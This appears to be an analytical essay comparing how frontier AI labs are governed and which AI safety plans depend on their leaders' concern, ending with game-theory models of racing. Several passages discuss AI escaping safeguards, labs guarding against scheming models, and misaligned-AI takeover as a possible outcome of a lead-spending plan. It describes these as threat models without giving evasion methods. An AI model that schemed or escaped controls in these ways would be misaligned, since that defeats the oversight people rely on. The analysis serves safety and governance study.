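OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman but couldn't keep him out, because the staff could leave with him. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to go unless the board resigned, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman. If they had left, the board would have controlled a company with hardly any researchers, while Altman rebuilt it inside Microsoft with fewer restrictions.

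The letter doesn't prove that the staff were unconcerned about catastrophe, because even an employee who was terrified of AI could have had other reasons to sign. The board had barely explained why it had fired Altman, and employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Some liked Altman, and some probably signed because everyone around them was signing.

More about the board's reasons has since come out in court records from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever said he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Much of the evidence was screenshots from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He also testified that, after the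 firing, the directors discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI, and that he opposed it.

The dispute was therefore mainly about whether the board could trust Altman, rather than about a model it wanted to stop. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so safety was part of it. But a law firm that reviewed the events for the new board attributed them to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about safety or the pace of development. We still don't know how staff would react if a board stopped a particular model and showed them the test results. They might well accept the decision, since they wouldn't be losing their chief executive.

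A fight at Anthropic could go the same way as the one at OpenAI in 2023. If the trust's directors fired Amodei, the other six founders could leave with him, and rivals would quickly hire them. Most existing shareholders also have to wait up to 180 days after the listing to sell most of their stock, so a crisis before mid-May 2027 could wipe out much of what employees expect to receive. The trustees know this, which might make them reluctant to act even if they thought they should.

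### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind has a Responsibility and Safety Council and an AGI Safety Council led by Shane Legg. Under the company's framework, one of these councils or a compliance council at Google reviews the plan for a model that reaches a warning level. The Future of Life Institute says it is unclear which body, if any, could halt a release independently of the executives.

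Those executives answer to Alphabet, where Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have just over half the shareholder votes. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for more legal independence, partly so that one company wouldn't control AGI. Google ended the talks in 2021, according to The Wall Street Journal. So Hassabis can hold back a model as long as Alphabet's management trusts his judgement, but he would have little formal protection if it stopped trusting him.

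At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes, so the directors can't block him on anything shareholders decide, and he could replace a board that tried to fire him. If Alexandr Wang wanted to stop a model because it might escape human control, he would have to persuade Zuckerberg. On another safety issue, The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Meta resisted shareholder activists over children's safety for years, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the issue.

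Elon Musk has a similar position at xAI, because the stock market listing of its owner, SpaceX, concentrated power in his hands. He could stop a model on his own. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI has no procedure linking failed safety tests to release decisions, so an engineer who wanted to stop a model would have no written rule to cite.

The Institute also found no clear governance structure at Z.ai and recommends that Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba each publish a whistleblower policy. The Chinese government might intervene before staff at any of these companies did.

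### Who left OpenAI, and why

Staff can't usually overrule a chief executive, but they know things that outsiders don't, and some have given up a lot to say them. Jan Leike's complaint in May 2024 that OpenAI was putting "shiny products" ahead of safety was one of many. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance, had left OpenAI that April because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly as it approached AGI. In August, he told Fortune that nearly half of the roughly 30 OpenAI staff working on AGI's long-term dangers had left.

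Not everyone left for the same reasons. Miles Brundage led a team that advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI. When he left in October 2024, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready. But he also said he wanted to be more independent and publish more freely, and he made no accusation against OpenAI as serious as Leike's. OpenAI then disbanded his team.

In June 2024, 11 current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", six of them anonymously. They asked the labs to stop using agreements that ban criticism about risk and to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and outside experts. They also asked the labs to let staff criticise the company openly and not to punish people who go public after other channels have failed.

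They had good reason to ask, because Vox had reported in May that departing OpenAI staff could lose equity they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Kokotajlo refused to sign, though he believed it would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. His refusal is strong evidence that his concern was sincere, even though OpenAI later dropped the terms and he kept the stock. Altman said he hadn't known about the equity clause.

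Like OpenAI, Anthropic had banned criticism of the company in some of its severance agreements. It admitted this in July 2024 and said it wouldn't enforce those terms. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers think Meta's whistleblowing policy is reasonable on paper, but they criticise Meta for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

California's SB 53 now protects employees of frontier labs who report a catastrophic risk to the authorities, and requires large developers to have a channel for anonymous internal reports. But it can't protect employees from being quietly left off the next important project, which is a more common worry than being sued.

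### Resignations and reorganisations in 2026

In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned and wrote in a public letter that "the world is in peril". He said he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, including inside the company. He was worried about several crises and gave no example of a dangerous release. Jacob Coxon's resignation in September was a more direct warning about AI.

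These two cases show that some of Anthropic's staff think it isn't careful enough. But they are weak evidence that Anthropic is less careful than its rivals, because it hires so many people who worry about catastrophe, and a lab where nobody worried would have no resignations of this kind.

Half of xAI's twelve founders had left by February 2026, though most didn't give safety as their reason. Former employees told The Verge that safety was "a dead org" there, and one said Musk was trying to make the chatbot "more unhinged". Former employees can exaggerate, but their account fits with the Institute's failure to find a meaningful safety team.

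OpenAI's biggest change came in July. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, told staff he was leaving, and the safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said this would give safety staff "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, describes the change as part of a long series of safety departures and disbanded teams.

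Chen's argument is sound but incomplete. A separate safety team often sees a model when it is nearly finished, when changing it is expensive and everyone wants to launch. Someone present when researchers choose the training data can prevent a problem instead of reporting it. But the new arrangement also makes one executive responsible both for progress and for warning that it has gone too far. If Glaese's researchers are late and her safety staff want another month of testing, she has to decide against one of her own teams, and Altman may never hear that they disagreed.

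Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI still has its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks from its models. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, as part of what Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, calls a restructuring. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. The two accounts could both be partly right if OpenAI moved the people and kept the name. OpenAI still had a head of preparedness in July, hired earlier in the year. Outsiders could settle the matter if they knew how many people work for that person and whether they can delay a launch.

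### How much do letters and resignations tell us?

More than 1,100 people had signed another letter, "Pacing the Frontier", when it launched in July 2026, compared with the 13 who signed in 2024. The increase suggests that speaking up about the pace of AI has become much easier, but it doesn't show that most lab employees are concerned. Even if every signatory had worked at Anthropic, they would have been only about a fifth of its staff.

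Comparing labs by the number of signatures would also be a mistake, because a lab with fewer worried employees can produce more signatures. Suppose two labs each have 1,000 employees. At the first, 600 are worried about catastrophe, but they trust their managers and only 5% of them sign, which makes 30 signatures. At the second, only 100 are worried, but they are angry and 40% of them sign, which makes 40.

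Resignations are a similarly misleading guide to how many employees share the concern. People who leave over safety are unusually worried, rich, or employable. Someone on a work visa may share all their concerns but stay. Others stay because they think they can do more good inside, and we rarely hear from them because their employer would have to approve what they said.

Departures also change how common the concern is inside each lab. Leike went from OpenAI to Anthropic, and so did John Schulman, one of OpenAI's co-founders. If worried people keep moving to the lab they trust most, they will make up a larger share of its staff and a smaller share everywhere else, even if nobody changes their mind.

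A good survey would avoid most of these problems by drawing names at random from each lab's staff, letting people answer anonymously, and reporting how many refused. No lab appears to have published one. In the best-known survey of the field, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2023, 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues gave a median chance of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control. Only about 15% of those invited took part, and many respondents worked at universities, so the result is weak evidence of what the people who train frontier models think.

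### Would the concern survive a new chief executive?

| Lab | Who appears to hold the concern | Who controls the choice of the next chief executive | Would it survive? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | The founders as a group, and many staff | A board on which the trust elects the majority | Probably, while most of the founders stay |
| OpenAI | Altman, some senior researchers and an unknown share of staff | Directors whom the Foundation appoints | Partly |
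| Google DeepMind | Hassabis, Legg and some researchers | Alphabet | Among researchers, but perhaps not in release decisions |
| Meta | Perhaps Wang | Zuckerberg | There is little at the top to lose |
| xAI | Musk | Musk | Probably not |

Anthropic is the only one of these labs where a group of founders who share the concern can outvote the investors. If Amodei left, the other six would still control the Class F share. The bigger danger is that they all misjudge something, such as how safely Anthropic can build the next model, because nobody outside the group could easily correct them.

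Anthropic's concern about catastrophe is less secure once its founders leave. When the Class F share disappears, directors will start serving three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election at a time, so that a buyer can't quickly take over the board. The trust would then matter most, and its trustees choose their own successors. In the 2030s, Anthropic's concern may therefore depend on whether people like Shah and Bernanke choose replacements who share it.

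At OpenAI, the current rules would let Altman's successor overrule the Safety Advisory Group. Kolter's committee could still halt a release, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, has been more openly worried than Altman. But many of the people who would once have supported them left in 2024. OpenAI's directors also learned in November 2023 how the staff may react if they fire a popular chief executive, and a popular one who didn't care about safety would be just as hard to remove.

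Hassabis and Legg have had longer than most lab leaders to hire people who think as they do, so many of Google DeepMind's researchers probably share their concern. A successor could keep all those researchers and still release models faster, because the councils have no clear power to object. At xAI, it is hard to find anyone besides Musk whose concern affects decisions, and he has not yet turned his own into a procedure that would work without him.

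## Which safety plans need the labs' cooperation?

Some safety plans need cooperation from every frontier lab, some only from the leading lab, and one only from a few employees. A careless new chief executive would therefore wreck some plans and barely affect others.

Which plan people favour depends partly on how hard they think the problem is. The forum post *Plan 1 and Plan 2* contrasts working for a strong international slowdown with trying to make superintelligence go well during a race. People who expect the race to end in catastrophe are more likely to work on the slowdown. People who think a little safety effort would be enough, or at least easier to get than an international agreement, are more likely to prepare for the race.

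Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, sorts plans against misalignment by how much will there is to carry them out. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, which summarizes a plan he drew up with a co-author, uses the same letters:

- Plan A: governments and labs agree to slow AI development down for years.
- Plan B: there is no such agreement, but a government wants to buy time for its own country's labs and might sabotage foreign projects to get it.
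- Plan C: a responsible lab is 1 to 12 months ahead of its rivals, and its leaders will give up much of that lead.
- Plan D: the leading lab keeps training more capable models, and its safety staff can't stop it.

Safety researchers can't choose which of these situations they end up in. Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris worries that too much planning assumes a responsible developer with a big lead. In *Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025), he describes a cautious lab as one that wants less than a 1% chance of its AI escaping in the first year of use, and less than 5% if the AI tries hard to get around the safeguards. He doubts any lab will be able to hold itself to that standard under competitive pressure.

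### Stepping aside for a safer rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for precautions. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The details would vary, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

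If a careful lab were one month ahead of OpenAI and four months ahead of everyone else, it could stop to work on safety for only a month before OpenAI overtook it. If OpenAI stopped competing and helped, the careful lab would have four months, along with OpenAI's researchers and computers.

The plan works only if another lab deserves help and OpenAI is willing to give it. OpenAI's leaders would have to care more about AGI going well than about building it themselves, and they would have to trust the other lab's methods. In November, Altman said he didn't know whether Anthropic's approach was safe. The Charter also doesn't say who decides whether a rival qualifies or how far ahead it must be. When three labs can claim the lead in one season, OpenAI can always say that no rival is about to build AGI first.

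One reader of Shlegeris's post doubted that a lab would yield even to a leader it considered responsible. Labs keep some of their progress secret, so a lab may be unable to tell that another is far ahead. The reader suggested that labs find ways to prove a lead without revealing how they got it, and also make enforceable promises to yield, but no lab has announced such a plan.

The promise still stands on paper. OpenAI's website carried the Charter in June 2026. When Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025, one of her conditions was that the new company use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In Delaware, the attorney general represents the people a non-profit is supposed to benefit, which for OpenAI means all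 of humanity. So she might be able to enforce the promise, though a court could decide that using a document's principles doesn't mean obeying every sentence in it.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors the restructuring, says the promise distinguishes OpenAI's mission from an ordinary AI company's. In September the coalition asked OpenAI to confirm the promise, and describe any preparations for keeping it, in its first annual report on the mission. OpenAI doesn't appear to have answered publicly.

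OpenAI's newer statement, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), lists five principles and doesn't mention stepping aside. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. That would be useful, but OpenAI could do it while still competing. He also promises to be open about changes to the company's operating principles, but he doesn't say that the one about stepping aside has changed.

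One reasonable argument against the Charter's promise to help a rival finish first is that it would leave one fewer strong lab to keep the winner in check. Altman writes that a small handful of companies shouldn't control superintelligence, and in November OpenAI said it wanted many companies to succeed, rather than a race with a single winner. But the Charter expresses concern about the race itself, which more competitors make worse.

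The OpenAI Foundation could press the company to keep the promise, because it appoints the company's directors. Not For Private Gain reports that Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety committee, testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance. Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, joined the Foundation's board in September. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page critical of the company, he and Kolter are the only ones among the Foundation's 11 directors who don't also sit on the company's board. Asking for a delay is a much smaller step than telling a company preparing to list its shares to stop competing, so the promise is too unreliable to use in planning for AGI.

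### Spending a lead on safety

A lab that is several months ahead can stop for several months and still be first. It can use the time to study its most capable model, strengthen its safeguards, or find out whether the model is deceiving anyone. This is Greenblatt's Plan C, and *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* divides it into four stages:

1. The lab prepares while its models are still too weak to be a major danger by themselves.
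2. Once AI roughly triples the pace of the labour that goes into AI research, the lab puts its models to work on safety and guards against them scheming.
3. When the models are capable enough to take over both AI research and safety research, the lab stops making them more capable. It spends most of its lead on making them trustworthy.
4. It hands the work over to them, with some of the lead left so that they don't have to rush.

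The lab stops late because more capable AI makes each month of the pause more productive. If the lab uses three months of its lead when AI triples the speed of safety research, it gets nine months' worth of work. If it waits until AI multiplies the speed by ten, it gets 30 months' worth. But it then has to work with more dangerous models, and it may lose control of one before the pause begins.

At first, Plan C needs only the leading lab to cooperate. That lab's leaders must be willing to make large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months. The roadmap still assumes that they will lean towards going ahead and accept a large chance of an AI takeover to improve their odds of winning. It calls a takeover by misaligned AI "arguably the most likely outcome" of the plan. It recommends the plan as the best use of limited time, and predicts that real labs will act much less reasonably.

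It is doubtful whether any lab has a big enough lead to use as the plan requires. A lab typically spends seven weeks at the top of Epoch AI's index, which is near the bottom of the range the plan assumes. Anthropic came closest to using a lead this way when it restricted Mythos, though much of that time went into defences against hacking. A lab may also not know how big its lead is. In November, OpenAI said its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and that it increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards.

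If the leading lab doesn't care about misalignment, it will use its lead to sell more or to get further ahead. If a careful lab has no lead, pausing will mostly let other labs pass it.

Even a responsible leading lab will eventually need its rivals' cooperation, because they will build equally capable models a few months later. If the lab has found a way to make AI safe that adds little expense or delay, its rivals will probably adopt it. If the method takes much more money or time, rivals who are racing hard will refuse. The leading lab would then have to stay far enough ahead to protect everyone, persuade governments to stop the others, or sabotage them, which could itself amount to one company taking over the world.

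The roadmap also considers a lab that stops improving its models and lets itself be overtaken. The lab could put everything into safety research and offer the results to whoever is ahead. Unlike OpenAI's promise, this doesn't require the new leader to be careful, only willing to use the results. It would also show governments that the lab was serious. A chief executive might object that rivals wouldn't implement the research properly, but the roadmap warns that this argument could be self-serving. The roadmap says companies are very unlikely to choose this option because their chief executives will push to stay ahead, but that in hindsight it might look like the obviously moral choice.

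### Anthropic's race to the top

Anthropic's plan is meant to influence rivals who don't share its concern about safety. Amodei calls it a "Race to the Top", by which he means showing that careful practices are possible and using competition to spread them, rather than building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei describes several ways this can happen. Other labs can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Detailed reports on its risks help the public oversee the industry. Careful practices also attract good researchers, which gives other labs a reason to match them. When a candidate who liked a particular practice accepts a job at Anthropic, Amodei asks them to mention it to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

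This is Amodei's own account, and candidates who have just accepted a job have some reason to praise whatever their new employer is proud of. But there is outside evidence that labs copy each other. Most large labs published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, and OpenAI agreed to host embedded evaluators within days of Anthropic's announcement.

The plan needs one concerned lab and rivals who compete with it for the same staff and customers. Those rivals can act entirely out of self-interest, so the plan requires less of them than most others do. It works best for practices that recruits notice and that are easy to adopt. A rival can publish a framework without slowing down, but it gains much less by copying a decision to hold back a model, because it can sell its own model while the careful lab waits. Labs can also copy each other in weakening their commitments, as when several made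 their pause pledges depend on what their rivals do.

The main objection is that Anthropic also speeds up the race, which Amodei admits. The strategy is justified only if Anthropic makes the world safer than it would be without the company, which is Amodei's stated aim.

Whether Anthropic lowers the total risk depends on how much its example makes rivals safer and how much its competition shortens the time for safety research. Nobody has measured either. For example, if three rivals would each carry a 4% risk of catastrophe without Anthropic, the total would be about 12%. If Anthropic's example reduces each rival's risk to 3% and its own models add 1%, the total falls to 10%. But if its competition also brings dangerous AI a year closer, and another year of research would have reduced each rival's risk to 3% anyway, the total without Anthropic would have been 9%, and the company would have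 made things slightly worse.

Critics and supporters can therefore agree that Anthropic has improved other labs' practices and still disagree about whether it should exist. Someone who thinks that even Anthropic's practices are far from adequate will care more about the lost year than about spreading those practices. A supporter can reply that OpenAI and Google would have raced each other anyway, so the world lost much less than a year because of Anthropic. That reply is weaker now than when Anthropic was behind the other labs, because its models regularly rank first and it has more influence on how fast the others move.

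If Anthropic's leaders stopped caring about safety, the company would be another fast competitor with a good reputation, and its rivals would have one less reason to improve.

### Using AI to do alignment research

Several labs hope that AI will do much of the work of making later AI safe. Researchers would first align a model about as capable as they are. Many copies of that model would then study how to align a slightly better one, people would check the results, and the process would repeat. Anthropic and Google DeepMind rely on some version of this, and the pause in Plan C is meant to make time for it. Amodei expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or misuse.

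AI that speeds up AI research can also speed up alignment research, so safety work won't necessarily fall behind as progress accelerates. But that depends on what labs assign their automated researchers to do. Labs already assign most of their human researchers to making models more capable, and they will probably do the same with automated ones, especially if a rival is two months behind and the same systems could extend their lead.

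A lab could answer that today's models aren't dangerous enough to justify moving most of its staff, and that it will change its priorities when they are. This argument has some merit, since more capable models can do more useful safety work. But the lab would be promising to make its largest sacrifice when it has the most to lose. The OpenAI team that reportedly never got its promised computing power was supposed to build an automated alignment researcher.

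The evidence from 2026 is a little more encouraging. Anthropic is moving technical staff to safety and security, and its 14-day rule gives safety work first access to a new model.

Labs may not need to change their priorities much for the plan to work. In a lab with 1,000 researchers, 50 on alignment and the rest on capabilities, AI that multiplies everyone's output by 20 would give alignment the equivalent of 1,000 researchers and capabilities the equivalent of 19,000. Those 1,000 could be plenty if alignment becomes harder only slowly as models improve, but the lab is no better off than before if alignment becomes harder as fast as capabilities research speeds up.

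Alignment research might also benefit more than capabilities research from extra AI workers. Capabilities research depends heavily on large training runs, so a lab with thousands of new AI researchers may not have enough computers to test their ideas. Some alignment research needs less computing power. But people have to check alignment research, and they may not be able to judge work by a system that knows more than they do.

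Only one lab with a top model has to provide the resources for alignment research if it publishes the results, but every lab that builds equally capable AI has to use them. The first lab's leaders must be willing to give scarce computing power to this research when rivals are close. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* predicts that labs will instead make their models more capable too quickly, and will probably never decide to hand the work over to AI. People will keep formal control while development becomes too fast for them to follow, so AI will be in charge without anyone having checked that it was ready.

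### A coordinated slowdown

A coordinated slowdown is the only one of these plans meant to end the race. If all the labs slow down together, none falls behind by being careful, and researchers have longer to solve alignment before anyone builds superintelligence.

The most ambitious version is *AI 2040: Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, leads this forecasting group. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with him on the 80,000 Hours Podcast, describe the plan as roughly a decade of slower, transparent development. The slower pace would also help countries share AI's benefits and avoid concentrating power in a few hands. *Introducing Plan A* calls it a "wish list" rather than a prediction. In its scenario, the world is heading for a badly controlled burst of AI progress until the United States, with unusual foresight and determination, changes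 course.

The labs have proposed something much milder. According to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman says pacing means going more slowly than a lab could, not stopping. OpenAI now writes a safety case, an argument that an activity is safe enough, before reinforcement learning that it expects to make a model much more capable. Altman hopes other labs will do the same, and says government help would matter most for coordination between countries.

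In November, OpenAI added that labs should pass the first shared capability threshold only if people can still monitor their models. It also published figures that it considers competitively sensitive, on its models' perplexity over time. Rivals can use these figures to judge how fast OpenAI is moving. A slowdown would require sharing much more information of this kind.

How many labs have to take part in a slowdown depends on how long it is supposed to last. Meta, xAI and the Chinese labs were about seven months behind the leaders in mid-2026. If only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind stopped completely, the others would catch up in about seven months. If the three leaders went at half speed instead, the gap would shrink by half a month every month and close after about 14 months. A year at half speed might therefore need only those three labs, though they would have to accept losing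 most of their lead. A decade's slowdown would need every lab that could reach the frontier in that time, including some that don't exist yet.

The followers might slow down too if much of their progress comes from the leaders. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* considers a case in which Chinese labs advance mainly through leaked American models and methods. An early slowdown in America would then barely reduce America's lead, because the Chinese labs would have less to copy. But this works only while American security is bad, and the same thieves could steal a dangerous model.

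A voluntary slowdown requires the leaders of every lab involved to be concerned about the risk and to have some confidence that the other labs are complying. Four of the nine lab heads have endorsed a slowdown in some form, and Zuckerberg has rejected one. A slowdown required by law depends much less on their concern, since a chief executive who dismisses the risk of extinction can still obey a regulator. Governments have to be concerned instead, including both Washington and Beijing if the slowdown is to last.

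Some researchers consider halting dangerous AI development the least demanding plan, even though it sounds like a lot to ask. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* discusses a report in which Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher compare four possible futures. They prefer "Off Switch and Halt", in which countries build the ability to stop dangerous AI development and then use it. According to the post, this plan can succeed in several ways and depends on the fewest conditions. For example, it doesn't require anyone to solve alignment in a hurry. But it could still be unlikely to succeed, because it needs rival governments to agree.

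If the labs aren't concerned enough about safety, a voluntary slowdown lasts only until the least worried lab catches up or one lab suspects another of cheating. Game theorists have modelled when labs would keep such an agreement, and much depends on whether outsiders can check compliance.

### A few concerned staff at an indifferent lab

Shlegeris considers what can be done if a lab's leaders don't care. He imagines a lab that talks about AI risk in general, but where only ten employees take misalignment seriously. These employees can't stop a model or delay a launch. They can only make it easier for the company to let them work than to fire them.

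Those ten could collect evidence of danger to persuade others, add safeguards that make it harder for an AI to escape, and do alignment research. Their safeguards can't use many resources. They also can't inconvenience colleagues much, because a rushed company will remove anything that makes someone else's job harder. Shlegeris thinks ten thoughtful people could substantially reduce the risk from such a lab, and finds it "scarily plausible" that the world will depend on them.

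What the ten should do depends on their lab's position. If a careless lab is clearly ahead, careful labs further back should perhaps concentrate on safety research that the ten can bring into the leading lab, rather than on the risks from their own models. If several labs are level, the ten should concentrate on preventing a disaster at their own company, since others can do the research that benefits everyone.

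Readers disputed how much computing power the ten would get. Shlegeris sometimes imagines them with 3% of the company's total. One reader pointed out that ten people out of 1,000 would get about 1% if the company divided it equally, but thought they could argue for more because some of their projects would obviously be useful. Another thought 0.3% more likely, because a company that doubted the value of their work wouldn't give them an equal share. If a lab spent $10 billion a year on computing, 3% would be $300 million and 0.3% would be $30 million. The second reader still thought they could do useful safety work with the smaller amount.

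The same reader's bigger objection was that almost every useful safeguard disrupts someone else's work, since even asking another team for information interrupts that team. He conceded that the ten might be able to monitor the company's internal use of AI after the fact, particularly if the results also helped other teams. Another reader warned that a lab could divide its staff into groups that don't share information, stop hiring people who worry about misalignment, or move its most important project to a small trusted circle.

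So the plan needs a chief executive who will tolerate the ten, though not necessarily one who shares their concern. *OpenAI Report Card* counts four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved in about two years, though OpenAI denies disbanding one, the preparedness team. If a lab that employs many worried people keeps reorganising them, ten people at a less interested lab could easily lose their positions.

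Shlegeris usually advises people not to leave a company that has very few safety staff. He makes an exception for Anthropic, where so many people would try to add sensible safeguards that one more makes much less difference. His advice conflicts with Anthropic's plan for a race to the top, which works by attracting worried researchers away from other labs. Each one who moves may leave a careless lab with nobody to add safeguards. xAI, where graders found no meaningful safety team, might benefit more than any other American lab from ten such researchers, but it would probably have the most trouble recruiting them.

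### What each plan needs

| Plan | Labs needed | Attitude needed | Result if it is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step aside for a safer rival | Two: a careful lab close to AGI and a competitor that yields | The competitor's leaders put a safe outcome above winning and trust the other lab | The competitor carries on, and the careful lab has less time |
| Spend a lead on safety | Only the leader at first; later, rivals must copy its methods or someone must stop them | The leader will give up most of a lead of several months | The lead goes into sales or more capable models |
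| Race to the top | One lab to set the example, and rivals that want the same staff and customers | Concern at the first lab; self-interest is enough at the others | An ordinary race with one more fast competitor |
| Use AI for alignment research | One lab to do the research; every lab with equally capable AI to use it | Willingness to spend scarce computing power on safety when rivals are close | Capabilities outrun alignment |
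| Slow down together voluntarily | The leaders for about a year; every lab near the frontier for longer | Concern at each lab, and confidence that the others are complying | The slowdown ends when an unconcerned lab catches up |
| Slow down together by law or treaty | Every lab, under compulsion | Concern in governments; obedience is enough at the labs | Labs in countries outside the agreement carry on |
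| Rely on a few concerned staff | No lab as a whole; some staff at each careless one | Managers tolerate them | Nobody at the lab works on misalignment |

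## What happens to those plans when only some labs care?

A lab that ignores the risk of catastrophe can weaken a safety plan it never agreed to, because it limits how careful the other labs can be while still competing. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a rough idea of how large this effect is.

### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. The model has simple rules:

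- Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

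The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. When µ is large, a skilled team can take full precautions and still win. When µ is close to zero, the result depends on who takes the fewest precautions, so every team ends up taking none.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the follower can win only by cutting its own to just under 0.3, which makes winning worth about 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × (1 − 0.5), also 0.3, so the follower gains nothing by cutting safety. If the leader chose 0.7, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4 and would be better off doing so.

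In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A team can be more careful if it is further ahead or its rivals are friendlier.

The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
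| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Comparing these figures is useful, though they aren't forecasts. More enmity between teams makes a disaster more likely, and so do more teams, with one exception. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

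Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is just behind it, has an extra reason to take risks.

This seems to count against openness between labs, such as OpenAI's release of its perplexity figures in November, which thezvi calls "an excellent sign" in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Both views can be right. The teams in the model can use information only to compete because they can't make agreements, but if labs have agreed to slow down, they can use it to check that the others are doing so.

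### When one lab ignores the danger

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team fears a disaster equally. Suppose instead that the follower in the two-team example thinks a disaster is impossible. It takes no precautions, so its score equals its full capability. The leader, still 0.3 ahead in capability, now has to keep its safety level just under 0.3 to win, whereas it could have chosen 0.6 against a follower that shared its fears.

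Slightly reducing the enmity between the teams no longer helps either. A friendly follower that feared disaster would rather lose to a careful leader than win recklessly, but this follower doesn't think it is being reckless. If the careless team is ahead, the careful team can't win even by dropping every precaution.

A careful lab that is three months ahead of a careless rival can pause for at most three months in total before the rival overtakes it. If it expects to need three pauses, they can average only one month each. If AI doubles the rival's speed in the meantime, the rival catches up in six weeks. Once the lead is gone, the careful lab has to match the rival's pace or accept second place.

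### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

Even labs that all fear a disaster may fail to slow down together. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, explain why in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They use a game in which two companies each choose whether to develop AI responsibly.

Here is a version with invented numbers, in which each lab either slows down or races. The table shows what one lab gets.

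| This lab's choice | The other lab slows down | The other lab races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |
| Race, in an assurance game | 3 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better for each lab whatever the other does. So both race and get a payoff of 2 each, though they would get 4 each if both slowed down. Trust doesn't help, because even a lab that is certain its rival will slow down does better by racing.

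In the assurance game, which Askell and colleagues call a Stag Hunt, a lab prefers to slow down if the other does. Its leaders might fear their own rushed model, so that winning alone is worth only 3 to them. If p is the chance that the other lab slows down, slowing down is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so slowing down is better when p is above two-thirds.

Ruth, the fictional lab head who races because her rivals do, is in an assurance game. A leader who thinks extinction from AI is science fiction is probably in a prisoner's dilemma. If these two run the only leading labs and Ruth knows what her rival thinks, she will race too, even though she would slow down if her rival did.

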